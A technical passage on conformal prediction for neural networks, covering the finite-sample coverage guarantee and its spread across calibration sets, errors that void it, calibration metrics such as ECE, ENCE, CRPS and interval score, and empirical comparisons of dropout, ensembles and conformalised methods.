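Suppose the 19 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and no two scores are equal. Papadopoulos and colleagues imagine the data arriving in two stages. Twenty cases first arrive in no particular order, and a random shuffle then determines which of them is the new one. Because the network is already trained, each case has the same score wherever the shuffle puts it. The new case's score is therefore equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks.

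The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest of the 20. If it is, at most 17 calibration scores are below it, so it can't exceed q, the 18th smallest calibration score. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 are below it, so it is larger than q. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

The same argument for any n gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than 1, it follows that

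1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The table gives the exact coverage at a nominal level of 90%.

| Calibration points n | Rank k | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 (infinite interval) | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 15 | 15 | 93.8% |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% |

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case also takes one of the ranks. With ten calibration points, the ninth smallest error covers 90% of them but would cover only 82% of new cases, because the new score is among the nine smallest of 11 only 9/11 of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the correction as requiring slightly more than 90% coverage on the calibration set. In the 19-error example, the margin covers 18 of the 19 calibration outcomes, or 94.7%, to cover 90% of new ones.

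Ties between scores don't affect the lower bound, but they can push coverage above the upper bound. If many calibration errors are exactly 3.0 and q is also 3.0, the interval covers every new case whose error is 3.0. Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability of such a tie to the upper bound. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties and restores the original bound.

The upper bound on coverage matters when conformal inference is the standard for judging other methods. If its intervals could cover 97% of outcomes at a nominal 90%, they would be unnecessarily wide, and an ensemble could appear to improve on them without using any real information about uncertainty. With 999 calibration points and no ties, average coverage is exactly 90%.

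### Why a poor network still has the right coverage

The proof uses the ranks of the scores and assumes nothing about their size. The coverage guarantee therefore holds whether the errors are normal or heavy-tailed, even if their typical size varies with the input or the network predicts poorly. It also holds for small calibration sets, because the proof doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

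If every error in the example were five times as large, the margin would be 34 megawatts instead of 6.8. The intervals would be 68 megawatts wide and nearly useless to the operator, but they would still cover 90% of outcomes. If a programming mistake added 10 megawatts to every prediction, the margin could grow to as much as 16.8. The signed-error version would fully correct this mistake, since both ends of the interval would move back by 10 megawatts.

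Even a meaningless score gives the right coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are random noise. With five possible diagnoses and a 90% coverage target, each diagnosis then has a 90% chance of being in the set, regardless of the patient. The set therefore contains the true diagnosis 90% of the time and includes 4.5 diagnoses on average.

The first experiments with the split form also show how the model affects interval width. Papadopoulos and colleagues predicted Boston house prices, which ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, using three variants of a regression method. They divided the data 100 times into 382 training cases, 99 calibration cases and 25 test cases. At the 99% level, two of the variants covered similar shares of prices (99.6% and 98.8%), but their median interval widths were $29,400 and $15,400, respectively.

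The coverage at the 90% level is harder to explain because it was too high, between 93.6% and 97.7%. With 99 calibration points and no ties, average coverage should be exactly 90%, and chance could hardly raise an average over 100 random splits by more than three points. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the result as confirmation that the method works, but the excess probably comes from how they ran the experiment or recorded its results, not from the method.

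A drawback of splitting the data is that the calibration cases can't be used to train the model. In the same study, intervals from a full conformal method had a median width of $7,500 at the 90% level, compared with $9,500 for the split form. At 99%, the full method's intervals were wider, at $18,800 compared with $15,600. Hatstatt and colleagues recommend avoiding the split when data are scarce. One of their alternatives, the jackknife+, trains a separate model without each data point in turn, so 500 data points would require 500 trained networks. It guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for nominal 90% intervals, although its actual coverage is usually close to 90%.

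Combining several random splits doesn't solve the problem either. Lei and colleagues considered making an interval from each of N splits and keeping only the values that all of them contain. To preserve the guarantee, each interval has to use a miss rate of α/N, which makes it wider. They proved that under fairly general conditions this widening outweighs the narrowing from taking the overlap, so they recommend a single split.

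### Coverage for one calibration set

The 90% in the proof is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. An engineer normally calculates one margin from one calibration set and keeps using it. If the 19 hours in that set happen to include unusually few large errors, the margin will be too small and its coverage will stay below 90%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, studied how far coverage can stray in this way. Let F(s) be the share of all future scores that are no larger than s, so that a margin of q has coverage F(q). If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, the values F(s₁), …, F(sₙ) behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a known distribution:

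coverage for one calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), the same value as in the rank argument. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), so halving it requires roughly four times as many calibration points. The table shows the spread at a nominal level of 90%. The tail figures for 30 points come from *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026).

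| Calibration points n | Rank k | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 0.065 | 20% | 8% |
| 30 | 28 | 0.052 | 15% | 4% |
| 99 | 90 | 0.030 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.009 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The 8% for 19 calibration points is the sum of two probabilities. Coverage is below 80% when the 18th smallest calibration error is smaller than the largest 20% of all errors, which happens when at most one of the 19 calibration errors comes from that largest 20%. The probability that none do is 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%, and the probability that exactly one does is 19 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁸, or 6.8%.

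The distribution is also lopsided when n is small. With 19 points, slightly more than half of all calibration sets give coverage above 91%, while a smaller number give much lower coverage and bring the average down to 90%. This happens because the margin depends on only the largest one or two errors, and it is hard to estimate from 19 cases how large such errors tend to be. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration points enough for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

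All new cases share the same margin, so their hits and misses are not independent. With 19 calibration points, the next two intervals both contain their outcomes with probability 81.4%, slightly more than the 81% that independence would give. If the calibration set is unlucky, every interval built from it is slightly too narrow.

Vovk's results also show how to guard against a calibration set that happens to give low coverage. With 99 points, the standard rule takes the 90th smallest score, and coverage is below 90% for 46% of calibration sets. Taking the 95th smallest score instead reduces this to 2.5%, but average coverage rises to 95% and the intervals get wider. The standard rule is usually the better reference for comparisons with other methods, because the stricter rule makes the intervals wider than 90% coverage requires. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*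 (2026) describes coverage for a given calibration set as an increasingly popular line of research.

The spread affects how to read a single conformal result. A coverage of 84% with 19 calibration points is within one standard deviation of 90% and gives no reason to suspect a fault. With 999 points, the same figure on a very large test set would almost certainly mean that the code has a mistake or the data are not exchangeable. Boman points out that a finite test set adds chance variation beyond that from the calibration set.

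### Mistakes that void the guarantee

The rank argument fails if anything distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases before their scores are ranked. Calibrating on training data is the simplest way to cause this. A network that has memorised its training outcomes has zero error on them, so the margin is zero and the intervals miss almost every new outcome.

Less extreme overfitting also reduces coverage considerably. Consider a linear regression with 50 coefficients, fitted to 100 cases with normally distributed inputs and noise of standard deviation 1. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the training cases and 1.4 on new ones, so a margin that covers 90% of the training errors covers only about 60% of new outcomes. Barber stresses in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* that this gap appears even when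 training and test data come from the same distribution. Using the calibration set to decide when to stop training, or to tune the dropout rate, brings back a milder form of the same problem.

Researchers can also void the guarantee by choosing the score after seeing the calibration errors. Suppose someone trains ten equally good networks, calculates a conformal margin for each from the same 19 cases, and keeps the network with the smallest margin. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the chosen network's coverage is the lowest of ten draws from the Beta distribution, and average coverage falls to about 78%. With 999 calibration points, it would fall only to about 88.5%. Real networks trained on the same data make similar errors, so the loss would normally be smaller, but the guarantee still wouldn't apply. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the network and the score using training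 data or a separate validation set before they calculate the calibration scores.

Papadopoulos and colleagues derive from their proof a condition for scores that use the calibration data. Each score can depend only on its own case, the training set, and the unordered collection of all the calibration cases together with the new one. Boman discusses scores based on the average calibration case with the same label, and recommends leaving each case out of its own average. This does not fully meet the condition, because the new case's score uses all n calibration cases, while each calibration score uses only the other n − 1 and never the new case. The difference is usually small, but an exact guarantee requires including the new case when computing the calibration scores, as full conformal prediction does.

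Counting dependent measurements as separate points is harder to notice, because the calibration set looks large. Suppose an engineer collects 500 readings, 100 on each of five days, and sensor drift gives all readings from the same day the same error. For 90% coverage with 500 points, the rule takes the 451st smallest score, which here is the error from the day with the largest error. A new day's error is no larger than this with probability 5/6, so coverage averages only 83%. Coverage also varies widely between calibration sets, falling below 80% for about a third of them, which would almost never happen with 500 independent readings.

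With five days as the calibration points, the rule would correctly give an infinite interval, because 90% coverage requires at least nine points. The same problem arises with several photographs of one patient or several measurements of one molecule. If new cases will come from new days, patients or molecules, the calibration set should contain one randomly chosen measurement per day, patient or molecule, and none of the days, patients or molecules in it should also be in the training data.

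Consecutive measurements can be dependent without forming such clear groups. Barber points out that a time series with dependence between successive values is not exchangeable, even if its overall distribution never changes. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Oliveira and colleagues that the ordinary split method stays approximately valid for a broad class of such series, with a small loss of coverage. But Ramos and colleagues also show that dependence among the calibration points changes the distribution of coverage, so the standard deviations in the table no longer apply.

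## Measuring miscalibration and allowing for chance

Conformal coverage varies with the calibration set, and any measured coverage also varies with the test cases. A tester has to allow for both before treating a gap between 87% and 90% as evidence of miscalibration. The checks below start with a simple count at one coverage level and end with scores for the whole prediction.

### Coverage at one level

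Suppose the 90% intervals of an ensemble contain 870 of 1,000 test outcomes. If the intervals' true coverage is c and the m test cases are independent, the observed coverage has a standard error of

√(c(1 − c)/m)

For c = 0.9 and m = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0095. The observed coverage of 87% is 3.2 standard errors below 90%, and a calibrated method would have coverage this low only about 0.1% of the time. The ensemble is almost certainly over-confident, and its true coverage is probably between 85% and 89%. With 100 test cases, the standard error would be 0.03, and chance could easily explain a coverage of 87%.

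This calculation applies to one trained ensemble, whose intervals stay fixed during the test. Retraining the ensemble would change its intervals and their coverage. The calculation also requires independent cases, and repeated readings from the same day are not independent.

When two methods are tested on the same cases, only the cases that one covers and the other misses matter for comparing their coverage. For example, one method might cover 900 outcomes and the other 880. If the first covers 25 outcomes that the second misses, and the second covers five that the first misses, the difference of 20 has a standard error of √30, or 5.5, and is unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts are instead 120 and 100, the standard error is 14.8, and the same difference could plausibly be due to chance.

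### Why 87% means something else for a conformal interval

A conformal margin calculated from 99 points already has a coverage that varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.030 (the Beta law). The test set adds its own variation. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of observed coverage when both sets are finite, known as the beta-binomial. If (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, its variance is

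α(1 − α)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 2))

The table gives the resulting standard deviations for 1,000 test cases at a nominal level of 90%.

| Intervals | Standard deviation of observed coverage | How far 87% is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ensemble intervals | 0.0095 | 3.2 standard deviations |
| Conformal, 999 calibration points | 0.013 | 2.2 standard deviations |
| Conformal, 99 calibration points | 0.031 | 1.0 standard deviation |

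With 99 calibration points, a correctly working conformal method gives an observed coverage of 87% or less about one time in six, so the result is consistent with the guarantee. But once the engineer has calculated the margin, it is fixed, like the ensemble's intervals, so the smaller standard error applies. These particular conformal intervals almost certainly cover less than 90% of outcomes.

The guarantee allows this because it averages over calibration sets. But a tester choosing between two finished sets of intervals should judge both by the smaller standard error. Allowing the conformal intervals a larger deviation because their method is sound would bias the comparison.

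According to Marques F., 128 calibration points are enough to keep long-run coverage within five percentage points of 90% for 95% of calibration sets. Keeping it within one percentage point for the same share of sets requires 3,448 calibration points.

Angelopoulos and Bates use the beta-binomial distribution to check implementations of conformal inference for mistakes. One way is to keep the trained network, pool its 1,099 calibration and test errors, and randomly divide them into new calibration and test sets 100 times. Coverage depends only on the ranks of the errors, so if there are no ties, the average coverage over the 100 divisions should be 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. An average of 87% would point to a mistake in the code.

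### Coverage at every level

A method can have the right coverage at 90% but not at other levels, so the tester constructs intervals at several nominal levels and plots observed coverage against nominal coverage. A calibrated method gives points near the diagonal, while an over-confident one gives points below it.

The table shows two calculated examples in which the network predicts a normal distribution. In the first, the predicted standard deviation is 20% too small. In the second, the real errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the predicted standard deviation happens to give the 90% interval exactly 90% coverage.

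| Nominal level | Coverage, standard deviation 20% too small | Coverage, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 61% |
| 80% | 69% | 83% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 95% | 88% | 94% |
| 99% | 96% | 97% |

The second network would pass a test at the 90% level alone, although its 99% intervals miss the true value almost three times as often as they should. This matters to users who care about rare, large errors.

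Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, describe several ways to reduce the curve to one number. The simplest averages the absolute gaps over J nominal levels pⱼ:

coverage error = (1/J) Σ |pⱼ − coverage at level pⱼ|

This gives 0.076 for the first network and 0.035 for the second. Another version, the calibration score, adds up the squared gaps between each predicted quantile's level and the share of outcomes that fall below it. It can detect predictions that are consistently too low, because too few outcomes then fall below the quantiles. The coverage of central intervals may not reveal this error, because a wide enough 90% interval can still cover 90% of outcomes when every miss is above it.

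Both versions have the same limits as marginal coverage. A network that ignores the weather and predicts the plant's overall distribution of output for every hour has a calibration curve on the diagonal.

The curve is also subject to chance. With 1,000 test cases and fixed intervals, its standard error is largest at the 50% level, where it is 0.016. All the points use the same outcomes, so they tend to move together, and ten neighbouring points below the diagonal are much weaker evidence of miscalibration than ten separate tests would be. The curve for the conformal reference needs a new margin at each level, but we can compute all the margins from the same errors on the calibration set.

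### Reliability diagrams for classifiers

For a classifier, the usual check concerns the probability of the top label, often called the network's confidence. The tester groups the cases into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct labels in each bin against the bin's average confidence. This plot is a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

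ECE = Σ (|B| / m) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

The sum runs over the bins B, and |B| is the number of cases in bin B. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Patients | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 97% | 91% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.2 percentage points. The diagram also shows that the network is over-confident mainly at high confidence, which you cannot tell from the ECE alone.

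ECE ignores the probabilities of all the other labels, so it can't replace a coverage test of the prediction sets. Opposite errors within a bin also cancel, which is a reason to use many narrow bins. But narrow bins contain fewer cases, so their results vary more by chance, and ECE counts this variation as error because it takes absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidence near 80% throughout, ECE averages about 4 percentage points with 1,000 cases in 15 equal bins, and 1.2 points with 10,000 cases.

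A simulation shows how large an ECE chance alone could produce. The tester generates artificial results in which each top label is correct with its stated probability, calculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. The observed ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is larger than nearly all the simulated values.

A similar measure for regression is the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE. It sorts the cases into bins by their predicted standard deviation and compares the typical predicted error in each bin with the typical actual error:

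ENCE = average over bins of |RMSE − RMV| / RMV

In each bin, RMSE is the root mean squared error and RMV is the root of the mean predicted variance. ENCE can detect a network that is over-confident where its predicted variance is low and under-confident where it is high, even if its overall coverage is right.

Like ECE, ENCE is positive even when calibration is perfect. Pernot (2023) showed in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* that for calibrated predictions ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 5,000 cases and 36 bins, it averages about 5%. Pernot suggests calculating ENCE for several numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of that number, and extending the line back to zero bins. On a dataset of 13,885 molecular energies, earlier researchers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Pernot's method gave about 2%, still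 clearly above zero. A few very large errors had inflated one bin, and a plain average over bins is always sensitive to such errors.

### Scores that combine coverage and width

Two methods with the same coverage can differ greatly in how informative they are, so the next quantity to report is average width. The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

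interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y lies outside the interval)

The distance is zero when the interval contains y. At the 90% level, 2/α is 20, so each megawatt of distance counts as much as 20 megawatts of width.

In the ten invented power-plant hours of the first section, the average width was 12 megawatts, and the two misses were by 2 and 3 megawatts. The penalties are 40 and 60, so the average score is 12 + 100/10 = 22. If every interval extended 2 megawatts further at each end, the average width would be 16 and only one miss would remain, by 1 megawatt. The average score would improve to 18, since lower scores are better.

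The factor of 2/α makes honest intervals the best strategy. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the score through the extra width, but subtracts 20d when the outcome lies above the interval. These two effects balance on average when 5% of outcomes lie above. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the interval between the true 5% and 95% points has the lowest expected score. A score is called proper if, as here, nobody can improve the expected result by reporting something other than the truth.

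The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the same idea to a whole predicted distribution. If F(z) is the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than z, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

It compares the predicted curve with a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. If the prediction is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. It also equals a weighted average of interval scores over all levels, in which high levels such as 99% have little weight. For a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, writing w for (y − μ)/σ,

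CRPS = σ [w(2Φ(w) − 1) + 2φ(w) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The preprint by Wibbeke and colleagues prints this expression with its sign reversed, which would make every score negative.

Both scores reward accurate predictions as well as calibrated ones. Suppose one network's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and its 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated. Another network's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but its intervals are half as wide as they should be and cover only 59% of outcomes. If the errors are normal, the expected interval score is 8.3 for the calibrated network and 6.3 for the over-confident one, which therefore ranks higher because lower scores are better. Dheur (2025) makes the general point in *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* that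 such a score does not identify the source of a bad result, so coverage has to be reported with it.

### How far the metrics agree

Wibbeke and colleagues tested whether conclusions about calibration depend on the choice of metric. They trained five-member ensembles on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, ranked the datasets by each metric, and compared the rankings.

On the real data, the metrics fell into two groups. The interval score, CRPS and log-likelihood produced similar rankings, as did the metrics based on coverage curves and bins. Agreement between the groups was poor, and some correlations were negative. On one dataset, the ensemble rated as highly reliable under the first group but received the worst rating under the second.

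Part of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks, because the scores in the first group probably ranked the datasets largely by how accurately the ensembles could predict them. Plain prediction error, which contains no information about uncertainty, also belonged to that group. The interval score and CRPS are also in the units of the outcome, so they are better suited to comparing methods on one dataset than to comparing datasets.

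The disagreement persisted when the researchers corrected the ensembles' uncertainty with four standard methods. For nearly every combination of dataset and correction, at least one metric improved and another got worse. Someone who chose the metric after seeing the results could therefore present almost any correction as a success or a failure.

To find out which metrics were right, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with known uncertainty and then distorted them. When they reduced all the standard deviations by 10%, the coverage-based metrics almost always detected the change, but the proper scores generally did not. The test counted only changes of at least 3% in a metric, which probably explains the result. For normal errors, the reduction lowers the coverage of a 90% interval from 90% to 86%, but it raises the expected interval score by only 1.5% and CRPS by 0.3%. Because the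 scores worsen so little, they are poor at detecting moderate over-confidence.

In another test, the researchers multiplied every prediction by 0.9, and most of the proper scores improved. The scores may have been correct, because the simulated predictions were the true outcomes plus random noise, and shrinking noisy predictions can make them more accurate. Multiplying these predictions by 0.9 reduces the mean squared error whenever the average squared outcome is less than 19 times the noise variance.

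The study recommends ENCE as the most practical metric, although the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC, gave the most stable results. CWC is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, with a penalty factor if coverage is too low:

CWC = relative width × (1 + e^(50 × shortfall)) if coverage is below the nominal level, and relative width alone otherwise

The penalty makes CWC very sensitive to chance. An observed coverage of 90% adds no penalty, but coverage of 87% multiplies the score by 5.5. Even a tiny shortfall doubles the score, and a perfectly calibrated fixed interval falls short in nearly half of all test sets. CWC also takes its best possible value, zero, for intervals of zero width that never contain the outcome.

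Wibbeke and colleagues found that the metrics need at least 500 to 1,000 test cases to give consistent results, and they suggest about 100 cases per bin. ENCE missed the damage more often in small datasets. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) also points out that ENCE has no threshold for deciding whether a method is calibrated. ENCE is useful for comparing methods on the same bins and test cases, but coverage with its standard error remains the better basis for deciding whether a method passes or fails.

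### Gaming the ranking by coverage and width

Researchers often take the methods that reach the nominal coverage and rank them by average interval width. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* that a method can rank first by giving some people worthless intervals.

In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years of a treatment and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, gives every patient an interval of zero to four years, which covers 60%. Another, Bob, gives a random three-quarters of patients an interval of zero to five years and tells the rest they will recover immediately. Bob's intervals also cover 0.75 × 80% = 60%, but their average length is 3.75 years instead of four. He therefore ranks above Alice, although he has no more information than she does.

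The general trick gives an empty or zero-length interval with probability 1 − p, and otherwise uses a conformal interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p. With p = 0.96 and a nominal level of 90%, the remaining intervals have to cover 93.75%. Average width falls only if raising the level from 90% to 93.75% lengthens an interval by less than about 4%. With normally distributed errors, it lengthens the interval by 13%, so average width rises. Min and colleagues prove that the trick never reduces average width when the scores are normal.

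The trick can succeed when the network is badly biased. If every prediction is about 10 units too low, nearly all the absolute errors are close to 10. A conformal interval then has to extend about 10 units either side of the prediction at any coverage level, so raising the level barely widens it. Min and colleagues added a bias of between 5 and 20 units to the labels of ten real datasets, and the trick shortened the average interval on nine of them. On bicycle-hire data, the average fell from 20.46 to 19.59 with coverage still at 90%. The gains were mostly small and depended on the added bias, which ranking signed errors would largely correct. But they show that a narrower average interval at equal coverage does not prove that a method's uncertainty estimates are more informative.

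The proposed safeguard is interval stability, which measures how much the width for one input varies when the method runs repeatedly with the same calibration data. It is zero for ordinary conformal inference with a fixed network and positive for the trick. Retraining a network also changes its intervals, so a positive value doesn't prove cheating. Cheating can also give a value of zero. For example, if Bob chose his unlucky patients by the last digits of their record numbers, each patient would get the same interval every time.

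The interval score is harder to game in this way because it depends on the size of each miss. At the 90% level, a zero-length interval that misses by 10 units scores 200. Giving such intervals to 4% of cases adds 8 units to the average score, far more than the width saved in the bicycle-hire example. The expected score of a random mixture of intervals is the average of their expected scores, so it can never be lower than that of the best single interval.

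### Whether zero calibration error is the right target

All these checks treat a gap between stated and observed frequencies as a fault. In *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, Gopal (2021) objects that we should expect such a gap when a model has limited data, even if it represents its own uncertainty correctly.

The argument uses a model with one unknown quantity θ, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Given θ, outcomes are normal with mean θ and variance 1. When θ is unknown, the model's prediction for each outcome is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Suppose that θ is actually 0.5, a plausible value. The model predicts that half of all outcomes will be below zero, but only 31% are. This gap appears even though the model's assumptions are all correct, and more test data will not close it because all the outcomes share the same θ.

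Conversely, a wrong model can have zero calibration error. If the outcomes really come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the calibration error is zero, but the model wrongly assumes that outcomes vary around some fixed θ with a variance of only 1.

Gopal proposes a posterior predictive check instead. The tester picks one version of the model at random, simulates outcomes for the whole test set from that version, and calculates the full model's calibration error on them. For an ensemble, a version is one member, and for MC dropout it is one pattern of switched-off units. Repeating this gives the range of calibration errors to expect if the model is right. The calibration error on the real outcomes is evidence against the model only if it falls outside that range.

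This changes some verdicts. Gopal applied the check to ensembles and dropout networks trained on small photographs. As a zoom blur became more severe, their ECE rose sharply but stayed within the expected range. Other distortions, including two kinds of random noise, produced errors outside that range. On the power-plant dataset, dropout had the worst calibration error of the methods compared, but its errors fell within its expected range more often than the other methods' errors fell within theirs.

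A model can easily pass the check if its simulated values span a very wide range. In the image experiments, a model failed only if the real value lay outside that range. Gopal therefore prefers models with narrower ranges among those that pass. In a simulated example with a gap in the training data, a dropout network and an ensemble both passed inside the gap, but the dropout network's range was more than three times as wide.

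The main reply to the objection is that users act on the stated percentages. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who starts a treatment because a 95% interval lies entirely above a safety limit. If such intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician is more confident than the evidence justifies. The patient is no better off because some calibration error was to be expected. Gopal accepts that low calibration error can still be a goal, just as accuracy is a goal even when noise makes errors unavoidable.

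The objection is strongest against using calibration error to judge whether a model has represented its own ignorance correctly. It is a much weaker defence of intervals that have already failed a large test. In the example with θ, 1,000 test outcomes would reduce the standard deviation of θ from 1 to about 0.03. The model's predicted distribution for new outcomes would then be almost exactly right, so there would be no reason to keep its old intervals. The same applies to the conformal intervals with 87% coverage. Their method allowed for the shortfall in advance, but the engineer can now use 1,000 more errors to correct the margin.

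## What the comparisons have found

Studies of the same uncertainty method report very different coverage. On one power-plant dataset, 90% dropout intervals covered 35% of outcomes in a version that ignored noise and 94% in one that allowed for it, although the same researchers ran both and the networks predicted equally well. The result of a comparison with conformal inference therefore depends on how the researchers built the intervals. It also depends on how much labelled data each method received.

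### Designing a fair comparison

Conformal inference needs a calibration set, which an ensemble could use for training instead. If both methods train on the same 4,000 cases and only conformal inference gets another 4,000 for calibration, the comparison favours conformal inference. If the ensemble trains on all 8,000, its intervals may be narrower just because its predictions are better. Running several versions of each method separates these effects. The table assumes 8,000 labelled cases, excluding the test set.

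| Version | Training cases | Calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Raw method, all data | 8,000 | 0 |
| Raw method, reduced data | 4,000 | 0 |
| Conformalised method | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Conformalised point predictor | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The point predictor is an ordinary network that outputs one number, with the same conformal margin for every input. Each pair of versions answers a different question:

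- The raw method on all data and on reduced data: how much are the extra training cases worth?
- The raw method on reduced data and the conformalised method: what does the conformal step change, given the same trained network?
- The raw method on all data and the conformalised method: which makes better use of 8,000 labelled cases?
- The conformalised method and the conformalised point predictor: do the method's uncertainty estimates make intervals narrower at equal coverage?

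A researcher can conformalise a set of intervals by scoring each calibration outcome on how far it lies outside its interval, with a negative score if it lies inside. Applying the usual ranking rule to these scores gives a margin to add at both ends. If the margin is 3 megawatts, an interval from 446 to 458 megawatts becomes 443 to 461. A negative margin shrinks intervals that were too wide. Another version multiplies all the widths by the same factor.

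All the methods in a comparison have to aim at the same nominal coverage level. Researchers often report a band of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction, which should cover about 95% of outcomes if the errors are normal, as *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) notes. Testing that band against a 90% target makes an over-confident method look better than it is.

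The choice of score can also favour one method over the other. Conformal inference gives an interval but no full distribution, so *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) fits a normal distribution to the width of each conformal interval before calculating CRPS. The result depends partly on this assumption of normality, which the interval score does not need.

Any method can do well or badly by chance on a single random split of the data. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) describes running plain dropout, conformalised dropout and a conformalised point predictor 20 times on each dataset to measure how much coverage and width vary.

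### Ten regression datasets at the 90% level

Dewolf and colleagues came close to the full design. They used ten datasets of 135 to 52,397 cases, divided each one at random 50 times, and kept 20% of the cases for testing. For the conformalised versions, they split the remaining cases equally between training and calibration. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 64 units. The table shows average coverage over the 50 divisions, first for raw methods trained on all the available data and then for their conformalised versions. Quantile regression trains a network to output the ends of an interval directly.

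| Method | Raw coverage, lowest to highest dataset | Raw coverage, average | Conformalised coverage, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, spread only | 31–96% | 62% | 90–91% |
| Dropout with predicted noise | 87–100% | 94% | 90–91% |
| Deep ensemble with predicted noise | 88–100% | 94% | 89–91% |
| Quantile regression | 81–100% | 90% | 90% |
| Gaussian process (eight datasets) | 78–93% | 88% | 86–90% |

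Average coverage across datasets can hide poor calibration on individual ones. Quantile regression's average was exactly on target, but it covered only 81% of outcomes on one dataset and nearly 100% on another.

Average coverage was between 89.0% and 91.3% in 77 of the study's 78 combinations of a conformal method and a dataset. The exception was the Gaussian process on the ship-propulsion data, with 85.9%. Chance can't explain this shortfall, given nearly 4,800 calibration points and 50 divisions of the data, so the cause is probably a computing problem.

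The variation in coverage between divisions also matches the theory. For the smallest dataset, with 54 calibration and 27 test cases, the beta-binomial distribution predicts a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, and the observed values were between 5.6 and 8.2. For the largest dataset, it predicts 0.4 points, and the observed values were 0.3 to 0.4.

### When the conformal step makes intervals wider

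Conformalising a method can make its predictions worse, because the calibration cases are held out of training. Dewolf and colleagues found that methods whose coverage was already roughly right tended to give narrower intervals without the conformal step. The table shows examples where the conformal step widened the intervals and examples where it narrowed them, with widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

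| Dataset and method | Raw coverage | Raw width | Conformalised coverage | Conformalised width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, Gaussian process | 88.7% | 1.01 | 90.0% | 1.23 |
| Robot arm, quantile regression | 90.8% | 0.86 | 89.9% | 1.08 |
| Robot arm, deep ensemble | 94.8% | 1.03 | 90.2% | 1.62 |
| Power plant, deep ensemble | 94.0% | 0.82 | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Crime rates, deep ensemble | 94.0% | 1.85 | 90.8% | 1.65 |

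On the robot-arm data, the conformalised ensemble was worse, with lower coverage and much wider intervals. The ensemble explained 93% of the variation in outcomes when trained on all the data, but only 70% when trained on half. On the power-plant data, halving the training set barely affected accuracy, so the conformal step could remove the intervals' excess width.

When the researchers used a smaller calibration set, with 75% of the data for training and 25% for calibration, intervals became 7% narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. This split still left hundreds or thousands of calibration points for most of the datasets, but it would leave only 27 for the smallest, too few for stable coverage.

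The researchers also tried training on all the data and calibrating on the same cases, to avoid setting data aside for calibration. Coverage fell sharply for some of the models, as the theory predicts.

### Whether the uncertainty estimates made intervals narrower

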